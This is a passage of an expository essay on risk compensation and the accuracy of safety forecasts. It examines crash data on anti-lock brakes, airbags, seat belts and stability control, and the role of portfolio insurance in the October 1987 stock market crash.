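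Evans also disputes that the experiment showed a full offset. The crashes that ABS apparently added were less severe than those it prevented, so Evans concludes that total harm fell even though the number of crashes did not. On that reading, which is reasonable, the experiment supports homeostasis if risk means the number of accidents but counts against it if risk means harm. However, nobody can identify which individual crashes ABS added, so Evans inferred the fall in harm from the mix of crash types, which is weaker evidence than the comparison of total numbers.

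### Seat belts and airbags

In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as they introduced seat-belt laws, using data on how many people wore belts. States with more dangerous roads might have encouraged belt use, so the analysis relied on the changes in use that the laws caused. Seat belts protect people in a crash but don't make crashes less likely, so if belts made drivers careless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen with belt use. Cohen and Einav found no significant sign of this. Belts reduced total deaths, though by much less than NHTSA had estimated, so a forecast can be much too high even without evidence that drivers compensated.

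Winston and colleagues criticized research based on state or national totals, because careful people may be the first to buy safer cars. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State about the cars they had owned from 1992 to 1996 and matched the answers with police accident records. In those years 271 drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with ABS. The researchers estimated the decision to buy and the chance of an accident together in one statistical model, so that careful buyers would not make the devices look better than they were.

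Neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. Winston and colleagues concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for "speedier trips." They stressed that drivers still benefited, because they arrived sooner at the same risk.

However, the data are much too thin to support that conclusion. The sample included only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. The central estimate is that airbags reduced such injuries by about 20 percent, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. The range within one standard error runs from a 5 percent increase to a 45 percent reduction, which includes both full offset and no offset. Winston and colleagues inferred considerable offset because NHTSA had predicted a reduction of as much as 40 percent. But elsewhere in the same article, they give NHTSA's prediction as 20 percent fewer injuries and up to 40 percent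 fewer deaths. Their central estimate matches that injury prediction, which implies no offset. They also had no speed data, so the faster trips are an inference.

A study by Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found more injury claims for car models after airbags were introduced. Harless and Hoffer later asked whether the result came from including rental cars. Airbags may have made some people drive worse, but neither study establishes that they did.

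### NHTSA's studies of ABS drivers

By the mid-1990s, American crash records showed that cars with ABS avoided some collisions but ran off the road more often. Risk compensation was one obvious explanation, and NHTSA tested it in two studies of ordinary driving.

The first, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1* (Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues, 2001), measured the speed of passing traffic from highway bridges at four sites in Ohio. A laser recorded each vehicle as it drove away, so drivers had no reason to slow down beforehand. The researchers used license plates to find out which vehicles had ABS. Of 7,464 vehicles, those with ABS averaged 69.9 mph and the others 69.5.

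The 0.4 mph gap is unlikely to be due to chance in a sample this large, but it may partly reflect the age of the cars. Cars with ABS tend to be newer, and people drove the newest cars about 1 mph faster than older ones. Brake type had no significant effect on speed once the analysis allowed for model year, site and road surface. The gap was also nearly the same on wet and dry roads. If drivers were trading the benefit of ABS for speed, it would probably have been larger on wet roads, where ABS helps most.

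The study also tested for an effect of brake type among only the vehicles at or above a given speed. Its text reports no significant effect for any of these groups, but the listed p-values for vehicles going at least 66, 67, 68 or 69 mph run from about 0.001 to 0.011, which would normally count as significant. The association disappears from 70 mph upward. Even if ABS caused the whole 0.4 mph difference, that is only about half of one percent, far too small to cancel a useful improvement in braking.

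The larger limitation is that the researchers worked only in daylight, at four sites on divided highways with a 65 mph limit. They could not see whether ABS drivers took bends faster on country roads, where extra speed would be most likely to send a car off the road. They also acknowledged that a minority, such as habitual risk-takers or drunk drivers, might compensate without changing the average.

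In the second study, *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.2*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2002) lent drivers six instrumented cars for two months at a time, so that each person drove for one month with ABS and one without. Brake type had no significant effect on speed, acceleration, steering, distance to the car ahead, lane changes or passing. The instruments did detect the expected differences between younger and older drivers, so they could pick up real differences in driving style. With only six cars, the study may have missed a small change, but it should have shown a large shift in ordinary driving.

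### When people use up the safety margin

NHTSA's results are hard to reconcile with the Munich results if all drivers respond to ABS in the same way. One explanation is that people compensate most when they can feel or know about a device and have something to gain by taking more risk. James Hedlund, an American road safety researcher, proposed an index along these lines in 2000, which Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid includes in its review. Its four factors are whether people notice the measure, are affected by it, have a motive to change their behavior, and are free to do so.

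Many American drivers do not meet the first condition. In a national telephone survey that NHTSA commissioned, 18 percent of drivers did not know whether their car had ABS, and 65 percent of those who drove with it had received no instruction on its benefits beforehand. ABS also activates only when a driver brakes very hard, so drivers who never do so have little chance to learn what it can do. In one test-track experiment, researchers pushed a Styrofoam car into the path of drivers who were not expecting it. On dry pavement, 69 percent of them did not press the pedal hard enough to activate ABS or, in cars without it, to lock the wheels.

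In another track experiment, by Smiley and Rochford in 1991, 20 people heard an explanation of ABS and then practiced emergency stops for 30 minutes. Twenty more heard the explanation but did not practice, and 40 drove with standard brakes. The drivers who had practiced with ABS drove faster than those with standard brakes. Those who had only heard the explanation did not drive significantly faster, although both ABS groups pressed the brake pedal harder. The experiment shows that drivers can adapt to ABS once they have felt it work, but speeding is unusually safe on a closed track without traffic or police.

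Taxi drivers meet more of Hedlund's conditions than most people. They spend all day in the same kind of car, and a quicker trip leaves time for another fare. Sagberg and colleagues (1997), in *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, observed Norwegian taxis in traffic. Taxis with ABS followed the vehicle ahead more closely than those without, while airbags made no comparable difference. This fits the explanation well, because drivers can use better brakes to follow more closely but cannot feel an airbag until a crash. However, the equipment was not randomly assigned, so drivers with newer taxis may have driven differently for other reasons.

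Racing drivers have even more to gain from speed. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* analyzes Formula One from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, a full offset. The drivers' response was larger when the analysis covered only changes in the chance that an accident would be fatal. Drivers cannot feel that kind of protection on an ordinary lap, but knowing about it seems to have been enough for professionals who thought about their odds of survival. The first condition is therefore better stated as awareness than as physical sensation.

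The explanation therefore accounts for most of these results, but mainly after the fact. The groups that compensated were professionals or people with special training, and the ones that did not were ordinary motorists, who differ from them in many other ways. A direct test would randomly assign some ordinary drivers to practice with ABS, then follow all the drivers on public roads for a year or more. In 2006 Winston and colleagues suggested that drivers might respond to new collision-avoidance systems by following more closely, speeding or paying less attention, a forecast that offers another test.

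### The dispute over homeostasis

Partial offset is no longer very controversial, but full offset still is. Wilde, Robertson and Pless set out the arguments for and against full offset in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety*. Wilde's evidence includes countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Accidents fell after the switch, despite the confusion, and later rose again. Wilde argues that drivers overestimated the new danger and took extra care until they learned that the roads were safer than they had thought.

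The episode is good evidence that perceived danger affects how people drive, but weak evidence that they aim for a fixed level of risk. Drivers who offset only part of a change in risk would also relax as the danger proved smaller than expected. Wilde also argues that making one stretch of road safer may move accidents to another. A study that measures only the treated stretch would miss any such shift, but researchers have to check in each case whether one occurred.

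Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety have been the theory's bluntest critics. Wilde had written that road safety research had developed and validated the theory. In *Risk homeostasis hypothesis*, O'Neill and Williams replied that "nothing could be further from the truth" and argued that studies have repeatedly refuted it. The institute also clashed with the British geographer John Adams, a prominent defender of risk compensation. In *Myth Inflation*, Adams recounts how the institute criticized an article of his in 2007 that called for the repeal of Britain's seat-belt law.

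Adams's more useful point is that accident counts alone can hide changes in behavior, whether those changes make people safer or put them at risk. In one survey, 80 percent of British seven- and eight-year-olds went to school without an adult in 1971. By 1990 only 9 percent did. If parents keep children away from traffic because they think it is dangerous, fewer children will die on the roads even if the roads are no safer.

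When studies find little or no offset, defenders of homeostasis can reply that people had no suitable way to restore their target level of risk, a possibility Hoyes et al. suggest in *Risk homeostasis theory*. The researchers let drivers in a simulator adjust their behavior freely and found that some behaviors more than made up for the change in risk. However, drivers in a simulator cannot be hurt, and overcompensating in one behavior does not show that total risk returned to its original level.

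The reply also implies that if compensation needs freedom to act, safety measures can produce lasting gains where people lack that freedom, as they often do. Airline pilots, for example, are not free to fly closer to mountains just because a ground proximity warning system has made it safer, and terrain crashes among US airliners stayed rare for more than a decade after the system was introduced. Wilde's theory does not specify in advance which activities to count or how long the adjustment should take, so almost any accident record can be made to fit it. A defender can answer that the pilots took their risks elsewhere, or that their target level of risk had fallen over the same years.

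## Anti-lock brakes and stability control, 1985 to 2025

Anti-lock brakes (ABS) worked almost perfectly on test tracks, and by 1994 more than half of new American cars had them, but they prevented hardly any deaths. Riskier driving was only one of several explanations. Electronic stability control (ESC), which shares much of its hardware with ABS, reached the market in 1997 and has prevented thousands of deaths.

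### How ABS works and what people expected

In an emergency, most drivers press the brake pedal either too gently, which makes the stop longer, or so hard that the wheels lock and slide. If the front wheels lock, the car goes straight ahead however far the driver turns the steering wheel, and if the rear wheels lock, the car can spin (Kahane and Dang 2009, *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs*).

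ABS monitors each wheel and releases its brake when the wheel is about to lock. When the wheel rolls again, the system reapplies the brake, and the cycle repeats many times a second for as long as the driver presses the pedal firmly. The driver can therefore brake hard and still steer. ABS works only during braking, so it doesn't help a driver who takes a bend too fast and starts to slide without braking.

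According to Evans, the 1986 German forecast of 10 to 15 percent fewer severe crashes came from the crash records of cars without ABS, so it depended on a judgment about which of those crashes better brakes would have prevented. In the US, sellers advertised better steering control and quicker stops on slick roads. They also promised a benefit in emergency stops on dry pavement, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Anti-Lock Brakes Slammed by Insurance Study*.

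Between 1988 and 1991, NHTSA tested 12 cars and 2 light trucks with ABS at its track in Ohio. Drivers braked as hard as they could in a straight line, with the system on and with it off. The testers recorded whether the vehicle yawed (turned away from its direction of travel).

| Surface | Stops with yaw, ABS off | Stops with yaw, ABS on | Stopping distance with ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry concrete | 6 of 46 | 0 of 46 | 5% shorter |
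| Wet asphalt or concrete | 106 of 276 | 0 of 276 | 14% shorter |
| Wet road sealant | 72 of 88 | 0 of 88 | 43% shorter |
| Wet epoxy, about as slippery as ice | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 | 10% shorter |
| Gravel | 24 of 41 | 0 of 42 | 28% longer |

Vehicles yawed in nearly half of the stops without ABS and in none of the 494 stops with it. Vehicles with ABS also passed every test that combined hard braking with a curve or a lane change. Gravel was the exception for stopping distance, because locked wheels push up a heap of loose stones that helps slow the car.

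These tests showed that ABS worked, but the drivers were experts who knew to press the brake pedal hard and steer gently. No test began with a vehicle that was already sliding. Congress nevertheless told NHTSA in 1991 to consider requiring ABS, and in January 1994 the agency asked the public for evidence of its benefits.

### The first crash records

Evidence arrived that same month, and the Roanoke Times' *New Brakes Not Fail-Safe, Study Finds* (1994) called it surprising. The Highway Loss Data Institute, an insurance industry research group, had compared claims for 1992 models that had ABS and their 1991 versions, which lacked it. ABS made little or no difference to how often owners claimed or how much the damage cost. Arvin Mueller, a General Motors vice president quoted by the car industry news outlet WardsAuto, insisted that the system worked "exceedingly well" but thought that many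 drivers did not understand how to use it.

The insurance data could not establish whether ABS prevented crashes, because many claims come from low-speed bumps in which ABS never activates. Evans later estimated from police records in five states that ABS cut crashes on wet roads by about 10 percent. If a fifth of all crashes happen on wet roads, that is a 2 percent reduction overall, too small for the insurance study to detect.

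A Swedish study in May 1994 found that cars with ABS had fewer collisions with other vehicles relative to run-off-road crashes, but it could not show whether the collisions had fallen or the run-off-road crashes had risen. Kahane (1994), in *Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Antilock Brake Systems for Passenger Cars*, found that both had happened. Kahane applied induced exposure to fatal crashes from 1989 to 1993 involving cars from the last two model years before a model got ABS and the first two after.

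| Fatal crashes, 1989–93 | Cars without ABS | Cars with ABS |
|---|---|---|
| Ran off the road | 431 | 463 |
| Hit or were hit by another vehicle on a dry road | 1,021 | 858 |
| First row divided by second | 0.422 | 0.540 |

The second row, dry-road collisions between vehicles, stands in for how much each group drove. Kahane chose these collisions because ABS had shown little effect on them. The cars with ABS had 16 percent fewer, mainly because they were newer and had spent less time on the road. If they had run off the road at the same rate as the older cars, they would have had 0.422 × 858, or about 362, fatal run-off-road crashes. They had 463, or 28 percent more.

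The increase is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the usual formula gives it a 95 percent range of about 9 to 50 percent. It could still be an overestimate if ABS prevented some of the dry-road collisions, because the second row would then understate how much the cars with ABS were driven. But to account for the whole increase, ABS would have had to prevent about 22 percent of those collisions, far more than any effect that showed up in the data.

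ABS also reduced fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads by 24 percent and fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by 27 percent. These gains almost exactly offset the extra run-off-road crashes, leaving a net reduction in fatal crashes of 2 percent, which could easily have been chance. Police records from Florida, Pennsylvania and Missouri showed a similar result for crashes of all severities.

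On July 12, 1996, NHTSA indefinitely put off any requirement for antilock brakes (ABS) on cars and light trucks, in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Antilock Brake Systems for Light Vehicles* (1996). The Associated Press' *Study Says Death More Likely With Anti-Lock Brakes* reported an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety finding that occupants of cars with ABS were 45 percent more likely to die in a single-vehicle crash. But the same study found fewer crashes that killed pedestrians, cyclists or people in vehicles without ABS, and little effect on fatal crashes as a whole. Mazzae, Garrott and Snyder, working on NHTSA's research program, described the net benefits as "much lower than originally expected."

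### The long-term record

From 1995, NHTSA, carmakers and insurers ran a campaign to teach drivers to keep their foot firmly on the brake, with the slogan "Stomp, stay, and steer." Three studies published between 2000 and 2002 found that the increase in run-off-road crashes had shrunk or disappeared. The safety community largely concluded that inexperience had caused the problem and that it had gone away as drivers got used to the brakes.

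This conclusion was premature. The new studies covered only two or three years of crashes, so they could have missed a moderate increase. They also did not account for airbags, which many models received at about the same time as ABS. Airbags prevent some deaths in frontal crashes, and an analysis that omits them will attribute the lives they saved to the brakes.

Kahane and Dang analyzed 38,251 cars in fatal crashes from 1995 to 2007, about ten times as many as the 1994 study, and corrected for airbags. Manufacturers had dropped standard ABS from several of the 60 models after 2000, either to save money or because buyers had stopped choosing it. In those models the newer cars were the ones without ABS, which helps separate the effect of the brakes from the effect of a car's age. The table gives the change in crashes for passenger cars with ABS.

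| Type of crash | Fatal, all roads | Fatal, wet or icy roads | All severities, all roads | All severities, wet or icy roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | −1% | +1% | −6% | −16% |
| Running off the road | +9% | +34% | +1% | +13% |
| Of these, hitting a fixed object side-on | +30% | +85% | +20% | +43% |
| Hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or animal | −13% | 0% | +8% | +8% |
| At-fault collisions with other vehicles | −4% | −12% | −17% | −37% |

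The 6 percent reduction in all crashes has a 90 percent range of 4 to 8 percent. Light trucks had 8 percent fewer crashes overall and 1 percent more fatal crashes, though the increase in fatal crashes was well within the margin of error.

The German forecast was for severe crashes, a category broader than fatal crashes but narrower than all crashes. In the United States, fatal crashes hardly changed, and crashes with nonfatal injuries fell by about as much as crashes in general. The forecast reduction of 10 to 15 percent was therefore at least somewhat too high, and wrong altogether for deaths, unless German roads and drivers differ greatly from American ones.

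ABS may still have been worth buying. Kahane and Dang put its cost at about $382 per vehicle, or $6.5 billion a year nationwide. They estimated benefits of $6.0 to $7.6 billion a year from fewer minor injuries and less damage, assuming ABS prevented no deaths or serious injuries.

### Why more cars ran off the road

ABS may not have caused the increase in run-off-road crashes. Carmakers might have made the same models sportier or more powerful in the year they added ABS, and so attracted faster drivers. Kahane tested this by repeating the 1994 calculation for similar cars that had not received ABS. Their newer versions had only 1 percent more run-off-road crashes than their older ones. Drivers' ages and drinking habits were also much the same with and without ABS. The later data further weaken this explanation, because General Motors models had more run-off-road crashes after gaining ABS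 in the early 1990s, and many of the same models had fewer after losing it a decade later.

Faults in early ABS designs are also an unlikely cause, because run-off-road crashes on wet and icy roads increased even for cars that received ABS after 1993 and for cars from manufacturers other than General Motors.

The car industry's preferred explanation for the increase in fatal run-off-road crashes was that drivers used the brake pedal wrongly. Many had learned to pump the brakes on a slippery road, which defeats ABS, and others took their foot off when the pedal began to vibrate. Kahane objected that such mistakes would cancel the benefit of ABS but should not make a car worse than one with ordinary brakes. They should also cause collisions with other vehicles, which had become less common on wet roads. The best evidence for the industry's explanation is that the increase in fatal run-off-road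 crashes fell from 28 percent to 9 percent after the public campaign. Part of that fall may be chance, since 9 percent is at the edge of the earlier estimate's range.

The economists David Harless and George Hoffer proposed in 2002 that the problem was mostly drunk drivers, who were slow to learn how the new brakes behaved. From 1993 to 1995, drinking drivers in cars with ABS had 64 percent more fatal crashes than expected, while sober ones had 11 percent fewer. Kahane and Dang found the same pattern in their longer record, where run-off-road crashes rose 54 percent for drinkers and fell 1 percent for others. But they traced it to the small comparison group for drinking drivers, which contained 272 crashes without ABS and 205 with it. Taken literally, those counts would mean that people drank much less when they drove a car with ABS. When Kahane and Dang used one large comparison group for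 everyone, the increase on wet and icy roads was 26 percent for drinkers and 23 percent for sober drivers, so alcohol is not the main explanation.

Risk compensation is harder to rule out. Kahane argued against it because drivers who felt safer and sped up would also have hit more vehicles, and they had not. But ABS helps a driver stop behind another car on a wet road and gives no extra grip in a bend, so drivers who went slightly faster everywhere could have fewer collisions in traffic and still run off the road more often.

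None of the drivers Evans asked could recall driving slower because of ABS, and many said they sometimes drove faster. In Oregon, owners of cars with ABS had 18 percent more speeding convictions, relative to other traffic offenses, than owners of the previous year's models without it. The standard error was 10 percentage points, and Evans could not correct for the age of the cars or confirm which car the driver was in when caught. NHTSA observed ordinary drivers and found little or no change in speed. Risk compensation may have contributed to the crashes, but nobody has shown that it was large enough to explain them.

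The remaining explanation is panic steering. A frightened driver may brake hard and swing the wheel at the same time. With ordinary brakes, the front wheels lock and steering has no effect, so the car slides straight on, often staying on the road. With ABS, the steering still works, so the car may leave the road or begin to spin.

Two patterns in the crash data fit this account. First, the largest increase was in cars that hit trees or poles side-on, which usually means they were already turning sideways. The second pattern comes from pickup trucks, many of which first received ABS on the rear wheels only. That version helps prevent spins but does not let the driver steer while braking hard. Kahane and Dang found no increase in run-off-road crashes when trucks received rear-wheel ABS, but most types of these crashes rose when four-wheel systems replaced it. The increases were not always large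 enough to rule out chance, but they are consistent with the steering explanation.

The direct evidence is weaker. NHTSA tested volunteers in a driving simulator and recorded others on real roads, and neither study found much sign that ABS led drivers to steer off the road. Kahane and Dang suggested that the steering need not be extreme. Hard braking on a wet road uses most of the tires' grip, so even a moderate turn may start a slide. Longer stopping distances on grass or gravel could also make matters worse once a car has left the road, but they would not explain why it left or why it was sliding sideways.

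After 15 years of research, Kahane and Dang wrote that they still had no "convincing explanation" for the increase. Panic steering, combined with some inexperience in the early years, best fits the pattern of crashes, but this explanation is still an inference from crash statistics.

### ABS on motorcycles

The engineering case for ABS is stronger on a motorcycle than in a car. A car with locked front wheels slides forward on four tires, whereas a motorcycle with a locked front wheel usually falls over. ABS can prevent that fall by keeping the wheel turning, even if the rider steers badly, so its benefit depends less on how a frightened person reacts. The history of ABS in cars shows that an engineering argument is weaker evidence than a crash record, but this one suggests that the system's value depends heavily on what happens when a wheel locks.

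### Stability control and its forecast

ESC deals with the kind of accident that ABS seemed to make more common. Its sensors measure each wheel's speed, the angle of the steering wheel, and the car's rate of turn and sideways acceleration. A computer uses these measurements to compare where the driver is steering with where the car is going. When the two differ, the system brakes individual wheels or reduces engine power. If the tail swings out in a left-hand bend, for example, braking the right front wheel helps turn the car back on course.

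Mercedes-Benz first offered ESC in 1997, and other makers of expensive cars soon followed. By 2004, American crash records included enough of these cars for NHTSA to measure the system's effect, so the agency based its forecast on real-world crashes. In 2007, NHTSA required ESC on all new cars and light trucks by September 2011. It forecast that once every such vehicle on the road had the system, there would be 5,300 to 9,600 fewer deaths and 156,000 to 238,000 fewer injuries a year.

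The early evidence was still limited because most of the vehicles were luxury cars and expensive SUVs, whose owners may drive differently from everyone else. *Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane, 2014) repeated the analysis with crashes up to 2011, by which time ordinary cars and pickups had ESC as well. The method was the same as for ABS. In fatal crashes, cars without ESC had 353 rollovers and 1,437 comparison crashes, and cars with it had 98 and 986. The ratio of rollovers to comparison crashes fell from 0.246 to 0.099, a reduction of 60 percent.

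| Type of crash | NHTSA's 2007 forecast | Kahane's 2014 result, fatal crashes only |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vehicle, cars | 34% fewer | 38% fewer (range 30–45%) |
| Single-vehicle, SUVs or light trucks | 59% fewer (SUVs) | 56% fewer (range 50–61%, all light trucks) |
| Rollovers, cars | "much greater" reduction | 60% fewer (range 49–68%) |
| Rollovers, light trucks | "much greater" reduction (SUVs) | 74% fewer (range 68–79%) |

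The forecast and the later result agree closely, although they cover somewhat different crashes and vehicles. ESC had no significant effect on fatal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, few of which begin with a loss of control. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects more careful drivers buying cars with ESC, because such drivers would probably have hit fewer pedestrians too.

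Webb (2025), in *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control*, found a smaller effect on rollovers. Webb estimated that ESC reduced single-vehicle rollovers by 48 percent, based on a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015, most of them not fatal. This estimate is compatible with the 2007 forecast of a reduction well above 34 percent for cars, but at first appears to fall short of the forecast for SUVs, which was well above 59 percent.

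Differences in method make the comparison less clear. Webb's 48 percent is an average for cars and light trucks together, with a 95 percent range of 16 to 67 percent. Webb also adjusted for how fast each vehicle was traveling. Without adjustments for speed and vehicle type, the same sample gives a reduction of about 58 percent. Webb left out more than half of the vehicles because they had no recorded speed. The analysis also measured rollovers as a share of all crashes, which understates ESC's effect on rollovers because ESC prevents many other crashes too. Webb's estimate for fatal rollovers was higher, though the difference could be due to chance. The result confirms that ESC prevents many rollovers but is too imprecise to show that the forecast was too high.

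### How many lives ESC has saved

Nobody can count the people who would have died without ESC, so NHTSA's *Estimating Lives Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) calculates the number from those who died with it. If a device prevents a share E of deaths and F people still die, then F/(1 − E) would have died without it, and the number saved is:

lives saved = F × E/(1 − E)

In 2015, 1,411 people died in single-vehicle crashes of cars that came with ESC as standard. With Kahane's figure of 37.8 percent for E, the formula gives 857 lives saved. Light trucks add 1,091, for a total of 1,949 after rounding. The total was 896 in 2011 and grew each year as more vehicles had ESC.

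These numbers are far below 5,300 because the forecast assumed that every vehicle had ESC. In 2014 about 46.5 percent of vehicles had it, and NHTSA estimated that it saved 1,575 lives that year. Scaling that estimate to full coverage gives about 3,400 lives a year, still well short of the forecast, but this figure is too low because NHTSA counted only lives saved in models where ESC was standard. It left out models where ESC was optional because it could not tell which buyers had chosen it.

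About 9,790 people died in the relevant single-vehicle crashes in 2015. A better estimate is how many of them ESC would have saved if all their vehicles had had it. The lower figures in the table assume that no optional system was installed and that all the vehicles without ESC were cars, in which ESC is less effective. The higher figures assume the reverse.

| Vehicles in the crashes | Deaths in 2015 | Lives saved a year if all had ESC |
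|---|---|---|
| ESC standard | 2,272 | 1,949 |
| ESC optional | 1,351 | about 590 to 1,110 |
| Remaining vehicles, treated as having no ESC | about 6,170 | about 2,330 to 3,450 |
| Total | about 9,790 | about 4,900 to 6,500 |

This total leaves out crashes between vehicles, which the forecast included. Kahane found that ESC reduced fatal crashes between vehicles by 16 percent when the driver of the vehicle with ESC was at fault, so the full number should be somewhat higher. The lower half of NHTSA's range of 5,300 to 9,600 therefore looks realistic, but the upper end looks too high for 2015, partly because fewer people were dying on American roads than when the agency made its forecast. The estimate depends on Kahane's percentages and on the assumption that ESC would work as well in older vehicles.

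### Why ESC succeeded where ABS did not

ABS and ESC differ most clearly in how much they depend on the driver. ABS cannot start until the driver brakes, and it helps fully only if the driver presses hard, keeps pressing and steers sensibly in the second or two before a crash. ESC can act when the driver does nothing, often before the driver has noticed the danger. It also corrects some bad steering that a car with ABS alone would follow.

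The two systems also prevent different crashes. ABS is most effective at preventing collisions between vehicles on wet roads, which are common but usually not fatal. ESC mainly prevents cars from sliding off the road, where they may roll over or hit a tree. Single-vehicle rollovers alone accounted for about a quarter of deaths among occupants of American cars and light trucks from 1982 to 2021, according to Webb. A device that halves such crashes will save many lives even if it barely changes the total number of accidents.

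Drivers may also have less opportunity to offset the benefit of ESC by taking more risks. Many never notice it working, so they have little reason to rely on it in a bend. Some surely drive faster because they know they have it, but the crash reductions already include any extra risk they take.

Part of ESC's measured benefit may be due to the failings of ABS. Every car with ESC also has ABS, and NHTSA's early evaluation compared these cars with versions that had only ABS. In that comparison, ESC cut fatal run-off-road crashes of cars by 36 percent. ABS alone was associated with a 9 percent increase in these crashes. Kahane and Dang multiplied the two changes (1.09 × 0.64 ≈ 0.70) and found that having both systems instead of neither reduces these crashes by about 30 percent.

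The ESC forecast was more accurate partly because it was based on better evidence. Forecasters for ABS had to work out from test tracks and old crashes how ordinary people would use a new ability in an emergency. For ESC, NHTSA waited until thousands of ordinary drivers had crashed or avoided crashing in cars that had it. Such records don't guarantee an accurate forecast, since the third brake light also did well in real traffic before its effect faded. But the brake light depended on catching the attention of other drivers, who got used to it, while a car's tires respond to ESC in the same way however many other cars have it.

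## Automated trading since the 1987 crash

NHTSA could check its forecast for stability control against thousands of fatal car crashes. Forecasts about automated trading are much harder to check because stock markets seldom collapse. Safety here means freedom from sudden price collapses, costly trading errors and failed firms. Cheaper trading is a separate benefit, since an investor who saves a cent on every share is just as exposed to a crash.

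Trading became automated in stages. In 1987, dealers known as specialists still set prices on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). An automated system named DOT carried orders to them, and some large investors used computer models to decide how much to sell. By 2012, high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, did about 30 percent of share trading in Britain and possibly over 60 percent in the US, according to the British Government Office for Science's *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* (2012).

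### What people expected

Sellers of portfolio insurance used computer models to tell pension funds and other large investors when to move between stocks and cash, promising gains in a rising market and small losses in a falling one. After the crash of October 1987, President Reagan appointed the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), often called the Brady Commission after its chairman. It found that pension fund managers had expected the strategy to cushion a sharp fall by letting them get out of stocks quickly.

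The task force described this expectation only after the crash, but the managers had already acted on it. Those who adopted portfolio insurance typically put more of their funds into stocks, and their buying helped push prices up. This looks like risk compensation by people who knew about the protection and could profit by taking more risk because of it.

On later electronic trading, the Government Office for Science wrote in 2012 that machines could increasingly do a range of market jobs "for less cost, with fewer errors and at much greater speed." It gave this as a reason firms would need fewer human traders, but did not say how many fewer errors to expect. Neither forecast included numbers, so only their direction can be checked against the record.

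### How portfolio insurance works

Suppose a fund has $100 million and its managers never want it to fall below $80 million. One simple rule is to hold stocks worth three times the fund's excess over $80 million and keep the rest in cash. The table follows the fund through three 10 percent market falls. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and each row shows the fund just before it trades.

| Market | Stocks | Cash | Total | Stocks the rule allows | Stocks to sell |
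|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| After one fall | 54.0 | 40.0 | 94.0 | 42.0 | 12.0 |
| After two falls | 37.8 | 52.0 | 89.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |
| After three falls | 26.5 | 60.4 | 86.9 | 20.6 | 5.9 |

The market is down 27 percent and the fund only 13 percent. The first sale, $12 million of the original $60 million in stocks, is about what the models of 1987 required. The task force reported that a typical model required selling more than 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall.

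The rule works only if the fund can sell its stocks at close to the price the model used. Suppose that after the first fall the fund finds no buyers until prices have dropped by another 20 percent. Its stocks are now worth $43.2 million and the whole fund $83.2 million, so the rule allows only $9.6 million in stocks. The fund must sell $33.6 million of stocks instead of $12 million. If prices fell a further 7.4 percent before it sold, the fund's value would drop to the floor.

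A single fund might still find buyers, but if many funds follow similar rules, they all try to sell at once. Their selling pushes prices down, and the lower prices trigger more sales under the same rules. A plan that would work for one fund can therefore be impossible for many to carry out together.

### October 1987

By October 1987, investors had between $60 billion and $90 billion of stocks under portfolio insurance, more than four times as much as at the start of the year. Most portfolio insurers sold index futures, contracts whose value follows a whole stock index, because this was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of stocks. Other traders, known as index arbitrageurs, then bought the cheap futures and sold the underlying stocks, which spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market in New York.

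On October 14, the government announced an unexpectedly large trade deficit, and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for takeovers. Prices fell, and the models began to require sales. The table gives the task force's figures for the next four trading days.

| Day | Futures sold by portfolio insurers | Change in the Dow Jones index |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, October 14 | $0.5 billion | −95 points |
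| Thursday, October 15 | $1.0 billion | −57 |
| Friday, October 16 | $2.1 billion | −108 |
| Monday, October 19 | $4.0 billion | −508 (22.6 percent) |

By Friday evening the insurers had sold less than $4 billion, although following their models would have meant selling at least $12 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70 percent of its remaining stocks on Monday. Other large traders could predict this selling and sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

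Automated trading also suffered from bad data on Monday morning. Many stocks had not opened, so the published index still used their Friday prices and made futures look far too cheap. Arbitrageurs sent orders to sell stocks and then got much lower prices than they expected. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's inquiry attributed similar distortions over the two days to trading delays and reporting lags (*Final Report*, 1988). In the afternoon, delays in the DOT system drove arbitrageurs away, which broke the link between the stock and futures markets. Futures ended the day down 29 percent.

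The financial system came closest to failing on Tuesday. Futures fell 27 percent in just over two hours, and false rumors spread that the clearinghouse, which guarantees trades, was in trouble. The clearinghouse owed two investment banks about $1.5 billion and did not pay them until late afternoon. No clearinghouse or major bank defaulted. The Federal Reserve had promised to supply money to the financial system, and large companies announced that they would buy back their own shares.

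The task force estimated that the insurers' formulas had required sales of $20 billion to $30 billion within a few days. The NYSE specialists who were supposed to steady prices had at most $3 billion to spend. The task force described an "illusion of liquidity", in which investors who could sell quickly on ordinary days assumed they could do so on any day.

It is less clear how much of the fall the insurers caused. They sold about $6 billion of stocks and futures on Monday, roughly 15 percent of the $41 billion traded in the two markets. Mutual funds sold heavily too, and share prices fell in London and Tokyo. Stocks had also been expensive by historical standards that summer. If the selling had been purely mechanical, prices should have recovered once it stopped, yet on Tuesday the Dow regained only about a fifth of Monday's loss. Investors had probably decided that stocks were worth less,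 and portfolio insurance made the fall faster and more dangerous, though nobody can say how large it would have been otherwise.
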